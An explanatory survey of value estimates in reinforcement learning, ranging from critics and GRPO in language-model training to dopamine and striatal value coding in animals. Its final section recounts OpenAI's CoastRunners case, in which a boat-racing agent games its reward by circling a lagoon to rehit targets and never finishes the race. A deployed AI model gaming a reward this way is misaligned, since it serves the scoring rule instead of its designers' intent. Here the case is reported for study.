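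*T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used such a warm-up for a 122-billion-parameter model that carries out long tasks by typing commands into a computer. The critic is a second network of the same size. The reward is the number of automatic checks the model's work passes, divided by 20, so the true value is an expected score rather than a probability. Sampling continuations would be harder here because researchers would have to restore the computer's files and running programs as well as the text.

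Before the main run, Yang and colleagues trained the critic on about 14,600 other tasks. Its explained variance in the main run never fell below zero and settled between 0.71 and 0.86. In an earlier run with an untrained critic, explained variance started at −33.6, meaning the critic's errors had almost 35 times the variance of the returns, and it was negative for 30 of the 58 recorded steps. The two runs also used different tasks and rewards, so training the critic beforehand may not explain the whole difference.

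A more accurate critic didn't always help the actor. In trials with a 27-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues doubled the critic's learning rate relative to the actor's, and the explained variance rose from −39 to +0.11, but the reward stayed flat. They concluded that the tasks and the reward were the obstacle. If nearly every attempt at a hard task earns 0, a critic can predict those zeros accurately without giving the actor anything to learn from.

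### Critics that reason before they answer

An ordinary critic produces its estimate in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue that this may be too little computation. Theorists have constructed tasks in which finding the value is as hard as any problem a computer can solve in a reasonable (polynomial) time, and they widely believe that a single pass can't solve all such problems. A network can solve them if it is allowed to write out enough intermediate steps. This argument doesn't show that estimating success on mathematics problems is one of the hard cases.

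Shan and colleagues held an 8-billion-parameter actor fixed and trained critics of different sizes to estimate the actor's chance of success, repeating each training run ten times. Ordinary critics with 14 billion parameters were about as inaccurate as those with 0.6 billion, and their errors varied widely between repeats. Generative critics, which write out their reasoning and then give a score from 0 to 10, were more accurate at every size, and their accuracy increased with size.

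A generative critic learns by reinforcement too. If it gives a score of 7, meaning a 0.7 chance of success, and the answer is wrong, its reward is 1 − (0 − 0.7)² = 0.51. Its average reward is highest when it gives the score closest to the true chance of success. Its instructions include the actor's size and recent success rate.

The value of a half-written answer depends on which model will finish it. OpenAI's GPT-5, a much stronger model than the actor, estimated this value with a mean squared error of 0.164 when it had no information about the actor and 0.129 when it did. The trained generative critic had an error of 0.051. Being good at mathematics was evidently not enough to predict how often a weaker model would succeed.

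Shan and colleagues also tested how often each kind of critic picked the best of several possible next steps:

| Possible steps | Chance | Ordinary critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The ordinary critic did better here than the one in the VinePPO study, perhaps because the actor it was learning about didn't change. The generative critic's squared error was 20% lower than the ordinary critic's on problems like those in its training, and about half as large on unfamiliar ones (harder competition problems and science questions).

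These gains improved the actor only modestly. After full training, its average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 51.9% with a generative critic and 50.4% with an ordinary one. Each round of training with the generative critic took about 2.1 times as much computation as standard PPO.

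## Agents trained without a conventional critic

Many developers now train language models by reinforcement learning without a critic. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), a critic is typically as large as the model it helps to train, so leaving it out saves a lot of memory and computation. The tests against sampled continuations also showed that critics' estimates are often inaccurate. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced its alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) write in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 did well without one.

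### Eight answers to one question

In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question, and the training program compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight answers and three are correct. The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.625 / 0.48, or about +1.29, and each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.77. GRPO then updates the model with much the same clipped objective as PPO, usually with a penalty for moving too far from a reference version of the model.

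The group mean is a Monte Carlo estimate of the question's state value, which is the model's chance of answering correctly. The estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 0.17 for eight answers. The program uses the mean as a baseline for one update and then discards it. If the question comes up again, the program samples eight new answers and calculates a new mean. The estimate is therefore never out of date, whereas a critic's can be, but it doesn't help the program estimate the value of other questions.

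The group mean is a temporary estimate of expected reward, and it can be accurate or inaccurate. If the model's true chance of success is 0.5, for example, a mean of 0.375 is too low. The training program holds this estimate and never passes it to the model.

The mean includes each answer's own reward, so the baseline depends on the action, which the earlier proof did not allow. Before the division, an answer's advantage is 7/8 of its own reward minus 1/8 of the sum of the others. The other answers are independent of this one, so their rewards add nothing to the average update. Wei and colleagues show that the average update is 7/8 of the policy gradient, so it points in the same direction.

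Dividing by the standard deviation can change that direction, because it gives some questions more weight than others. If only one answer in eight is correct, the standard deviation is 0.33 instead of 0.48, so the division magnifies that question's advantages about 1.5 times as much. The variant Dr. GRPO omits the division. In both versions, if all the answers in a group succeed or all fail, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them. If each answer has a 2% chance of success, this happens in about 85% of groups of eight.

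GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a wrong answer consists of 500 sound tokens followed by an arithmetic slip, the update makes the sound tokens less probable too. As with PPO at λ = 1, such errors average out only over many answers. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers often sample far more answers per question with GRPO than with PPO, because an advantage depends only on how an answer compares with the others in its group.

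Adding 10 to every reward would leave all of GRPO's advantages unchanged, so the training doesn't teach the model how much reward to expect. In this respect, the model resembles the lever agent that stored only preferences.

### When a stored estimate helps

Wei and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They gave both methods the same objective for the actor, so the two differed mainly in how they calculated advantages. The experiments covered two simulated control tasks, school and competition mathematics, and long tasks in which a model types commands into a computer. They also varied the batch size, the number of answers or attempts per update.

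They also varied how much PPO relied on its critic. In one version, the final reward had almost no weight in the advantage of a long answer's first token, so that advantage depended on the critic's later estimates. In the other two, the reward's weight was about 14% and 51%. The table shows the language models' average test scores, in percent.

| Task | Batch size | GRPO | PPO, reward weight near 0 | PPO, 14% | PPO, 51% |
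|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Computer tasks | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Computer tasks | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Computer tasks | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

The critic helped when there were few answers. With large batches it made no clear difference, and in mathematics PPO did worse than GRPO when PPO relied heavily on the critic. The differences on the computer tasks are less certain because each score comes from a single training run, while each mathematics score is an average over three.

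At a given batch size, PPO also trained on more questions, because it sampled one answer per question while GRPO sampled up to 16. PPO can use a single answer because its critic estimates a new question's value from what it learned on earlier ones. GRPO needs several answers to the same question to make that estimate.

Wei and colleagues explain the pattern with two quantities. The alignment c is the cosine of the angle between a method's average update and the true policy gradient, so it is 1 if they point the same way. The noise scale ν (nu) is the variance of the update from a single run, divided by the squared length of the average update. For a batch of B runs,

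expected cosine ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

A larger batch reduces the effect of noise but cannot raise the cosine above c. Suppose PPO has an alignment of 0.7 and a noise scale of 1,000, while GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 4,000:

| Method | Expected cosine, 100 runs | Expected cosine, 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| GRPO | 0.16 | 0.85 |

PPO's updates are better up to a batch size of about 1,900, and GRPO's are better after that.

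The researchers tested this account on the control tasks, where they could estimate the true gradient from about two million runs. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the formula predicted the measured cosines with a median error of 0.003. In all 90 comparisons at different stages of training on this robot, PPO's alignment was lower than GRPO's. Its noise scale was also lower in 66 of them. In the other 24, the formula implies that GRPO's updates were better at every batch size.

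The critic remained useful at larger batch sizes when tasks were longer. On Pendulum, where the agent swings up a pole, the batch size at which GRPO overtook the PPO version that relied most on its critic rose from 4 for 5-step runs to 256 for 25-step runs and 65,536 for 200-step runs. On HalfCheetah with 200 steps, the two PPO versions that relied less on their critics were still ahead of GRPO at the largest batch size. GRPO's noise scale also rose with task length, from 144 to 4,032 on HalfCheetah. In a longer run, a single final reward is used to train more actions, so each action's contribution is harder to identify.

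In the control tasks, PPO using its critic only as a baseline, without bootstrapping, scored within 0.004 (on a scale from 0 to 1) of the version with a reward weight of 51%. Most of PPO's improvement over GRPO in these tasks therefore didn't require the critic to replace any real rewards.

A more accurate critic didn't help the actor much. In the main mathematics experiments, one critic could read the reference answer and a worked solution, which the actor could not. Late in training, its estimates explained 97% of the variance in reward at the last token of an answer, compared with 53% for a critic without the extra information. But the actors' accuracy on validation problems differed by at most 0.9 percentage points at any batch size tested. The two critics were almost equally accurate near the start of an answer, which may be why greater accuracy later in the answer made so little difference.

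The computation the critic requires also affects the comparison. On the computer tasks, PPO with a batch size of 128 scored about as well as GRPO with 512, and used 91 hours of graphics-processor time to GRPO's 342. Preparing the critic took about 50 more hours, shared across all the PPO runs. At a batch size of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18–29% less computation.

### Predictions without a fixed meaning

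People decided to leave the critic out of GRPO, but a computer search could instead decide what an agent should predict. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) described it as an open question whether a search could discover alternatives to value functions and TD learning. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger search, whose results appeared in *Nature*.

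The search trains a neural network, the meta-network, to serve as a learning rule. The meta-network takes an agent's predictions and rewards and determines how the agent should change its policy and predictions. It starts with random connections, so its first updates are useless. Many agents learn from it in different environments, and the search adjusts the meta-network in the direction that improves their performance. The finished rule, DiscoRL, can then train new agents.

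DiscoRL still uses value estimates, since some of the agent's predictions have a meaning that the designers fixed in advance, such as the value of an action. The agent also outputs numbers with no assigned meaning, and the meta-network sets their training targets. After the search, the researchers found that some of these numbers tracked upcoming large rewards and how varied the agent's choices would soon be (the future entropy of its policy).

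The first version of the rule, Disco57, came from a search on 57 Atari games. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), it outperformed earlier hand-designed rules on those games, with an interquartile mean score of 13.86. The interquartile mean is the average after dropping the top and bottom quarters of the scores, which researchers usually scale so that random play is 0 and a human player is 1. Disco57 also worked well in environments that the search had not used, including the Procgen games. A second version, Disco103, came from a search on a more varied set of environments and was stronger.

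Nobody decided what the unassigned outputs should predict, so it is hard to say when one is inaccurate. Suppose one usually rises to about 0.8 shortly before a large reward, but on one occasion it rises to 0.8 and no reward follows. We can't call 0.8 an overestimate without knowing what amount it stands for. The output might still be wrong about which of two situations is likelier to bring a large reward, just as a thermometer with no markings is wrong if it reads higher on a colder day.

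On Shea's account, the output has this content only if its correlation with large rewards helps explain how the agent learns to collect reward. The researchers' finding doesn't establish that, because a different correlation might explain the learning, and the one with large rewards might be incidental, like the correlation between the lever agent's number and wear on the hinge. A direct test would be to raise the output when no large reward was coming and see whether the meta-network changed the policy as if one were. On Buckner's account, if the meta-network's corrections make the output a steadily better sign of large rewards, a rise without a reward is an error. Both accounts can apply even if the designers never said what the output means, since no one assigns meanings to an animal's internal states either.

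The output that tracks entropy would be easier to check, because we could restart the agent many times from the same state and measure how varied its choices were a few steps later.

### Reading a chance of success from a model's activity

A model trained with GRPO may predict its own success even though GRPO doesn't train it to. Researchers look for such predictions by training probes on the model's internal activity. They often measure a probe by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

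In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded the activity of language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters after the models had read a question but before they began to answer. The researchers trained a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of this activity, on trivia questions to predict whether the answer would be correct. The probe also worked on other sets of factual questions, and it predicted success better than the models' statements of confidence.

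Programming tasks gave a stronger result. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used 444 tasks and labelled each by whether the model's first program passed its tests. A linear probe on the activity at the last token of the instructions predicted these labels with an AUC of 0.88 on tasks it wasn't trained on. Instruction length alone gave an AUC of 0.66, so the probe wasn't just detecting length.

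Simple cues, such as question length, are harder to rule out in other studies. Xu and colleagues, who found that a few units carry most of the information about success, tested their probe on mathematics and science questions with four small models. Its average AUC was 0.67, while predictions based on question length scored 0.62. When they reran Moreno Cencerrado's method on the same questions, it scored 0.60.

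A model's success may also be harder to predict when it reasons at length before answering. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning setting. A linear probe had an AUC of 0.64 at predicting whether the most common of five answers would be correct. A nonlinear probe reached 0.76, so some of the information was in a form that a linear probe could not read. But the nonlinear probe did worse than the linear one at predicting the exact success rate.

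Even an accurate probe may have found something other than the model's estimate of its own success. Some questions are hard for almost every model, so a probe could do well by detecting difficulty. One check is to see whether a probe predicts the success of the model it reads better than the success of other models. Another is the ranking probe in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), which compares two answers to the same question:

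score = w · (activity for answer A − activity for answer B)

Here w is a list of learned weights. Anything that adds equally to both activities, such as the difficulty of the question, cancels out.

Xu and colleagues also trained a probe to detect TD errors within an answer. They estimated the value at the end of each paragraph by sampling continuations, and trained the probe to predict the larger changes from one paragraph to the next. They then had three models write four candidates for each next step and used the probe to choose among them. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems averaged 72.3%, compared with 66.1% with random choices. The probe improved the answers using information in the models' activity, but the result doesn't show that the models use this information themselves, because an outside program read it and made the choices.

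The units that predicted success in one model overlapped more than expected by chance with those in a second model, which was trained from the same base with PPO. PPO's critic is usually a separate network, so the overlap more likely comes from the shared base than from anything a critic learned.

### Does the model use the estimate?

The best evidence that models use their confidence to guide behavior comes from a study of when they decline to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) first gave models 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each. They measured confidence as the probability a model assigned to its chosen answer, adjusted to match how often such answers were correct. They then repeated the questions with abstaining as a fifth option.

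OpenAI's GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. A rise of 10 percentage points in its earlier confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Confidence predicted abstention much better than the difficulty or wording of the question did. The researchers had measured confidence before the model could abstain, so it couldn't simply reflect a decision to abstain.

However, GPT-4o used this information only loosely. It answered 63.7% of all the questions correctly in the first round and 69.1% of those it chose to answer in the second. The confidence scores had an AUC of 0.90, so a program that answered the same number of questions, choosing those with the highest confidence scores, would probably have been right on over 90% of them.

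In another experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a stated percentage, which varied from 0 to 100. Both the percentage and the model's earlier confidence strongly affected whether GPT-4o answered. This suggests that the model can compare its confidence with a threshold, as well as rank questions from easier to harder. Google's Gemma 3 27B hardly responded to the original wording of the instructions, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that made it abstain most reliably at the highest threshold.

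Researchers tested whether Gemma's confidence causes its decision to answer or abstain by changing its internal activity directly. They averaged its activity over 25 questions on which it was confident and 25 on which it was not, then took the difference between the two averages. Adding this difference to Gemma's activity on new questions made it abstain on 7.0% of them, and subtracting it made it abstain on 66.5%. When Gemma abstained less, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

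Kumaran and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real answers, and about a quarter to a change in how Gemma turned confidence into a decision. This analysis is less convincing than the size of the effect, because they chose the confident and unconfident questions by the gap between the probabilities of the best answer and of abstaining. Gemma picks the most probable option, so a change in that gap is almost the same as a change in the decision. The added activity may have made Gemma more likely to answer without changing any estimate of whether the answer was right. A better test would take the difference in activity between confident and unconfident questions from the first round, where Gemma couldn't abstain, and check whether adding it had the same effect.

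If a GRPO-trained model estimates its chance of success, the estimate might guide whether it answers, abstains or checks its work. GRPO would still use the group's mean reward as the baseline instead of this estimate. We could check the estimate as we would a critic's, by comparing it with the model's success rate over many sampled answers to the question.

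## Whether animal brains store value estimates

Neuroscientists can record and manipulate an animal's neurons, but no designer can tell them what its brain is meant to store. Reinforcement learning gives them several quantities to look for: TD errors, a critic's state values, action values and an actor's preferences. These tend to rise and fall together, which makes them hard to tell apart.

### Dopamine as a TD error

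Dopamine neurons lie deep in the brain and send fibres to the striatum, a large structure beneath the cortex that helps to select actions. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes experiments in which an animal saw a light, pressed a lever and received juice. At first, the neurons fired in a burst when the juice arrived. After training, they fired when the light appeared instead and hardly responded to the juice. If the juice didn't come, their firing dropped at the moment it was due.

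*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) showed that a TD error behaves the same way. Suppose the juice is worth 1 and comes one step after the light, with no discounting. The light comes on without warning, so we can treat the value just before it as 0.

| Event | TD error before training | TD error after training |
|---|---|---|
| The light comes on | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 1 − 0 = +1 |
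| The juice arrives | 1 + 0 − 0 = +1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| The juice fails to arrive | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

The burst at the light matters most because only an error that includes an estimate for the next state can be positive before any reward arrives. The lever agent would have no error at that moment, since there is no payoff yet.

An error of this kind depends on a stored estimate, and on Shea's account it is partly about that estimate. But it doesn't show where the brain stores the estimate or what the error trains. A Q-learning agent, which stores action values and has no separate actor, would produce the same pattern.

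Dopamine may also do more than signal errors. In experiments on mice, the strength of an animal's first dopamine responses to reward was related to how its behaviour later developed, but not to how its brain came to encode a cue's value. Altering dopamine by realistic amounts also had several effects that value learning doesn't predict. A model in which dopamine sets the learning rate for the policy, instead of supplying the error, predicts them. If that model is right, a large burst of dopamine means that the animal will learn a lot from the present event, not necessarily that the reward was better than expected.

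### Critic and actor in the striatum

Theorists proposed that dopamine trains a critic in the lower (ventral) part of the striatum and an actor in the upper (dorsal) part. O'Doherty, Dayan and colleagues (2004), in *Dissociable Roles of Ventral and Dorsal Striatum in Instrumental Conditioning*, tested this with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. In one task, participants chose between two pictures, one of which brought juice 60% of the time and the other 30%. In a second task, the computer chose a picture and participants only indicated which one. Both tasks involve predicting juice, but only the first involves learning what to choose, so a critic should respond to prediction errors in both and an actor mainly in the first.

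The scans fitted this proposal. Activity in the ventral striatum correlated with the prediction error in both tasks. Activity in part of the dorsal striatum correlated with it when the participants chose, but not significantly when the computer chose.

However, the scans measured responses to the error, not what the two regions store. An actor would produce the dorsal result, but so would action values that the brain updates only after the person's own choices. O'Doherty and colleagues allow for both, since they describe the actor as linking situations to responses alone, or to responses and their rewards.

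*Separate neural substrates for skill learning and performance* (2007) reported a different division of labour in rats. The ventral striatum was critical for learning, while the dorsal striatum was important for performance but not for learning. The first result would fit a critic that an animal needs only while it learns. The second fits the standard design poorly if the dorsal striatum is the actor, because the actor in the pole-balancing controller had to change its own weights to learn. The paper therefore describes the ventral striatum as a "director" instead of a critic.

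The ventral striatum doesn't look like a pure critic in monkeys either. *Role of the primate ventral striatum as a neural hub*, from March 2026, reports recordings from 125 neurons there while monkeys decided whether to accept an object and the reward that came with it. One typical neuron fired more for more valuable objects, but only when the monkey was about to accept. A critic's state value averages over the possible choices, so it wouldn't depend on which choice the monkey was about to make.

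### The dispute over action-value neurons

Many researchers have reported neurons in the striatum that encode the value of one action. The reported share ranged from 12% to 40% of the neurons recorded, depending on the significance threshold.

The usual test uses a task like the two-lever one, but the reward probabilities change from one block of trials to the next. Researchers fit the lever agent's learning rule to the animal's choices to estimate both action values on every trial. They then use regression to test whether a neuron's firing varies with each value. They count the neuron as an action-value neuron if its firing varies significantly with exactly one of the two values.

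In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) applied this test to neurons that could not have encoded the action values being tested. They paired action values from simulated sessions with simulated neurons or with neurons recorded in unrelated experiments.

| Neurons tested | Share classified as action-value neurons |
|---|---|
| Simulated, encoding an action value | 42% |
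| Simulated, with randomly drifting firing rates | 42% |
| Motor cortex of a monkey | 36% |
| Auditory cortex of anaesthetized rats | 23% |
| Simulated, encoding the probability of a choice | 38% |
| Expected by chance | just under 10% |

The regression's main fault is treating every trial as independent evidence. Learned values change slowly over tens of trials, and so do the firing rates of many neurons. A neuron that happens to fire quickly at the start of a block will probably do so throughout it. Hundreds of trials may then contain little more independent evidence than the four blocks they belong to, and a chance match with four blocks is not rare. Doubling the number of blocks didn't help, because the test counts the extra trials as independent too.

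Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein propose comparing each neuron's activity with the action values from its own session and from many others. A real action-value neuron should match its own session unusually well. When they reanalysed earlier recordings from rats, the share of action-value neurons fell from 32% to 3.6%, where chance alone would give about 2%. The rats may still have had such neurons, because the stricter test is less sensitive and, in simulations, found only 29% of the neurons that did encode an action value.

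The last simulated group in the table shows another fault in the test. These neurons belonged to an agent like the one that stored only preferences. It learned by REINFORCE and never calculated an action value. The probability of choosing an action rises with that action's estimated value and falls with the other's, so it correlates with both. But noise can hide either correlation. If each correlation has an even chance of reaching significance, independently of the other, exactly one will be significant half the time, and the test will then report an action-value neuron.

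Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) replied in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* with new tests on recordings from several brain areas. They concluded that slow drift could not explain all of the action-value signals, and that these signals were mixed with signals for other decision variables. Their results answer the objection about drift better than the one about preferences.

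*VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (November 2025) reports recordings from 5,109 units in the striatum of eight mice. Stimulating dopamine neurons was enough to create action-value signals in some of these units. This is stronger evidence than a correlation for the claim that dopamine shapes what the striatum encodes. But the action values again came from a model fitted to the mice's choices, and the activity could have correlated with the same values if the stimulation had trained preferences rather than value estimates.

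### Habits and policies without values

A brain might not need action values to explain much of what animals do. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without values*, model a habit as an action that grows stronger each time the animal performs it, whatever the result. In a simple version, every pull of a lever moves its habit strength h a tenth of the way towards 1:

new h = h + 0.1 × (1 − h)

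h starts at 0 and reaches 0.65 after ten pulls, whether the lever delivered a reward every time or never. h records what the animal has done, so it can't be an overestimate of reward.

A traditional test of habit is to make a reward less attractive, for example by letting a rat eat its fill, and see whether the rat still presses the lever that delivers it. This test can't separate a habit from a stored value, because a stored value also doesn't change until the rat presses again and experiences the poorer reward. A better test varies repetition and reward independently. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* reports that people favoured options they had chosen often, regardless of reward, though reward had a larger effect. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, from May 2026, found that a model in which habits grow through repetition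 alone accounted for people's learned sequences of actions.

Repetition alone can't explain why an animal first comes to favour the better lever. In *Habits without values*, a separate goal-directed system produces that initial preference using expected outcomes, so the model removes values from habits but not from the whole brain.

*Value-free reinforcement learning* (Bennett, Niv and Langdon, 2021) argues that animals may instead learn a policy directly from reward, as the preference agent does. *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (Hayden and Niv, 2021) describes two experiments that support this view. In one, by Li and Daw, people made choices between two options and after each choice saw what both would have paid. Their behaviour and brain activity suggested that they adjusted their preferences for the two options in opposite directions, as the preference agent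 does.

In the other experiment, Palminteri and colleagues had people learn which of two options brought more reward, and which of two others brought less punishment. Suppose one rewarding option gives +1 on 75% of choices and the other on 25%, while one punishing option gives −1 on 25% of choices and the other on 75%. The less rewarding option is then worth +0.25 on average, and the less punishing option is worth −0.25. When the researchers later offered options from both pairs, people tended to prefer the less punishing option to the less rewarding one. This makes sense if they had stored preferences, since they had learned to choose the less punishing option and avoid the less rewarding one.

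The result counts against stored action values on a single scale, but not against every kind of stored value. A person might store each option's value relative to the average for its pair. If the pairs average +0.5 and −0.5, an option worth 0.25 in the first pair has a relative value of 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, and an option worth −0.25 in the second has a relative value of −0.25 + 0.5 = +0.25. The second option then ranks higher, which matches people's choices. To calculate these relative values, the brain would need an estimate of each pair's average, which a critic supplies.

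Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, object that even learning a policy directly involves values, because policy gradient updates depend on action values. REINFORCE, for example, uses the return from a single run as a rough estimate of an action's value. The agent discards this estimate after the update, as GRPO does with its group mean, so Fox and Loewenstein call the value "volatile". Many experiments involve only one choice per trial, which makes the reward and the return the same, so the need for a value estimate is easy to miss.

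They also point out that this kind of learner usually has to remember a whole run before it can learn from it, a drawback that TD learning avoids. If dopamine does carry a TD error, its burst at the light is another reason to doubt that animals rely on volatile values alone, because an animal that waited for the return would have no basis for an error before the juice arrived.

### Economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex

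A related dispute concerns the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* sets out a theory that this region represents the values of the options in a decision. For example, some neurons there respond to an odour that signals juice, but respond less after the animal has drunk its fill of that juice.

Hayden and Niv doubt that the brain normally makes choices using values, by which they mean the worth of each item on a single scale that covers everything from food to free time. Value in this sense is closer to the reward for one step than to a critic's estimate of return, and they accept that a brain might contain a critic. They use the actor-critic design to show how an animal could choose well without knowing what each option is worth. If four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, the actor's final weights might be 0, 0, 1 and 0. One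 can't tell from these weights that the second action brings more juice than the first, or that the last two bring the same amount.

Hayden and Niv also reinterpret the recordings. In an early study of the region in monkeys, neurons responded weakly to an option when the alternative was better and strongly when the alternative was worse, as they should if they encode preferences. Neurons that encode value but adjust their limited firing range to the options on offer would do this too. Hayden and Niv suggest that other neurons may encode which juice is coming. With only three or four juices, the firing rates of some of those neurons will happen to follow the order of the juices' values. It is harder to explain this way why responses fall after an animal has drunk its fill, because the juice is still the same. But the fall is consistent with neurons encoding preferences, since those would also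 change.

*Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* (Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues, 2020) reports separate patterns of activity for value and choice in monkeys weighing costs against benefits. The value signal therefore did not just represent the choice, though it could have represented the strength of a preference.

### Telling a value from a preference

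In the lever task, adding 10 to both preferences changed nothing, while adding 10 to both stored values caused large errors. An experimenter can't add 10 to what a neuron stores, but can change the average reward from both levers. Suppose the levers give average rewards of 0.9 and 0.6 in some sessions and 0.4 and 0.1 in others, and the animal favours the better lever equally strongly in both. A neuron that encodes this preference should fire at the same rate in all sessions, while the firing rate of one that encodes the better lever's value should differ between the two kinds of session. The experimenter would still have to rule out that the neuron encodes a state value or alertness, which may rise when rewards are plentiful.

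Hayden and Niv propose a test of whether neurons encode an amount. If two separate offers of 0.1 millilitres of juice appear together for the first time, value neurons should respond as they do to a single offer of 0.2 millilitres. In 2021, they knew of nobody who had tried such a test. They also suggest changing a preference without changing the reward, for instance by showing an option more often. A value neuron's response should stay the same. In the experiments they cite, activity in the orbitofrontal cortex changed with the preference, which favours their case against value neurons.

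Another approach is to ask what the brain uses a signal for. In *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, Miller, Botvinick and colleagues (2022) gave rats a two-step task. A rat first chose between two ports. One choice opened the left outcome port 80% of the time and the right one 20% of the time, and the other choice did the reverse. The rat then had to enter the open port, which gave water with a probability of either 80% or 20%. These water probabilities swapped between the outcome ports without warning.

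The task separates the values a rat learns from the values it chooses between. The rat learns the values of the outcome ports from the water but never chooses between those ports directly. The values of the choice ports follow from those of the outcome ports. If the outcome ports are worth 0.8 and 0.2, the choice that usually leads to the better one is worth 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the other is worth 0.32. The rats' behaviour fitted a model that calculates these two numbers again on each trial. The model also had to include a tendency to repeat earlier choices regardless of reward, much like the habits in *Habits without values*.

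Recordings from six rats showed that neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex tracked the values of the outcome ports but only weakly tracked those of the choice ports. Miller and colleagues then briefly silenced the region in other rats. Their model reproduced the effect of silencing on behaviour only when they disrupted the role of expected value in learning, not its role in choice. The silencing result doesn't depend on a correlation with neural activity, so slow drift in firing rates could not have produced it.

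Like a critic's estimate, the signal supports learning without directly driving choice. But the rats don't seem to have been actor-critic agents. In the model that best fits their behavior, they choose by comparing values, which they work out as needed from the learned values of the outcome ports.

### Error signals in mouse cortex

In *Distributed representations of temporally accumulated reward prediction errors in the mouse cortex*, Makino and Suhaimi (2025) compared recordings from mice with an artificial actor-critic agent trained with a version of PPO. The mice used a joystick to move an object into a zone at the centre of an arena, and received water when it came to rest there. Trained mice often licked after a movement that fell short or went wide, which suggests that they had expected water. The researchers imaged neurons in five cortical areas and looked for activity that followed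 these misses.

If this activity signals a missing reward, it should increase with the reward the mouse expects. Three comparisons support this. A larger share of neurons responded to misses in trained mice than in beginners, although beginners missed more often. The share fell when only half of the successful trials brought water. When one side of the zone gave 10 microlitres and the other gave 1, 805 neurons responded to missing the larger reward and 362 to missing the smaller one. The artificial agent's errors changed in the same direction in all three comparisons. A signal that measured only how badly the object had moved would not be expected to depend on the reward.

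Some neurons responded mainly after several misses in the same trial, as if the errors had added up. The artificial agent also learned better when its updates used errors accumulated over several steps.

However, Makino and Suhaimi defined the agent's error as the reward minus the critic's estimate for the present state, leaving out the estimate for the next state that the usual TD error includes. Suppose a movement leaves the object just outside the zone, so there is no reward but the estimate rises from 0.8 to 0.9. Their error is 0 − 0.8 = −0.8, while a TD error without discounting would be 0 + 0.9 − 0.8 = +0.1. Negative signals after near misses therefore fit their version better than the usual TD error.

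The comparison also concerns only the direction of the changes. The researchers could not measure a mouse's expectation from moment to moment, so they assumed it was the same for every miss. They don't rule out that some of the activity reflected surprise at where the object went. They also could not remove only the error neurons to see whether learning suffered, and they acknowledge that the signals might only accompany similar processing elsewhere in the brain. If nothing in the mouse used the signals, they would be like the values left unused in the pole-balancing controller after learning had stopped.

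## What would make a value estimate correct

The boat-racing game CoastRunners gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for making progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and didn't finish the race, but the agent scored 20% higher on average than human players.

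In a simplified version of the game, a perfect circle of the lagoon earns 0.1. The actor hits nine targets in ten, so it averages 0.09 per circle. Each circle counts for 10% less than the one before, and nothing ends the run, so the true value V of being in the lagoon under this policy satisfies V = 0.09 + 0.9V, which gives V = 0.9. Driving the course to the finish would earn 0.75. The critic's estimate for the lagoon is also 0.9, which matches the expected return exactly but assigns a high value to something the designers regard as a failure.

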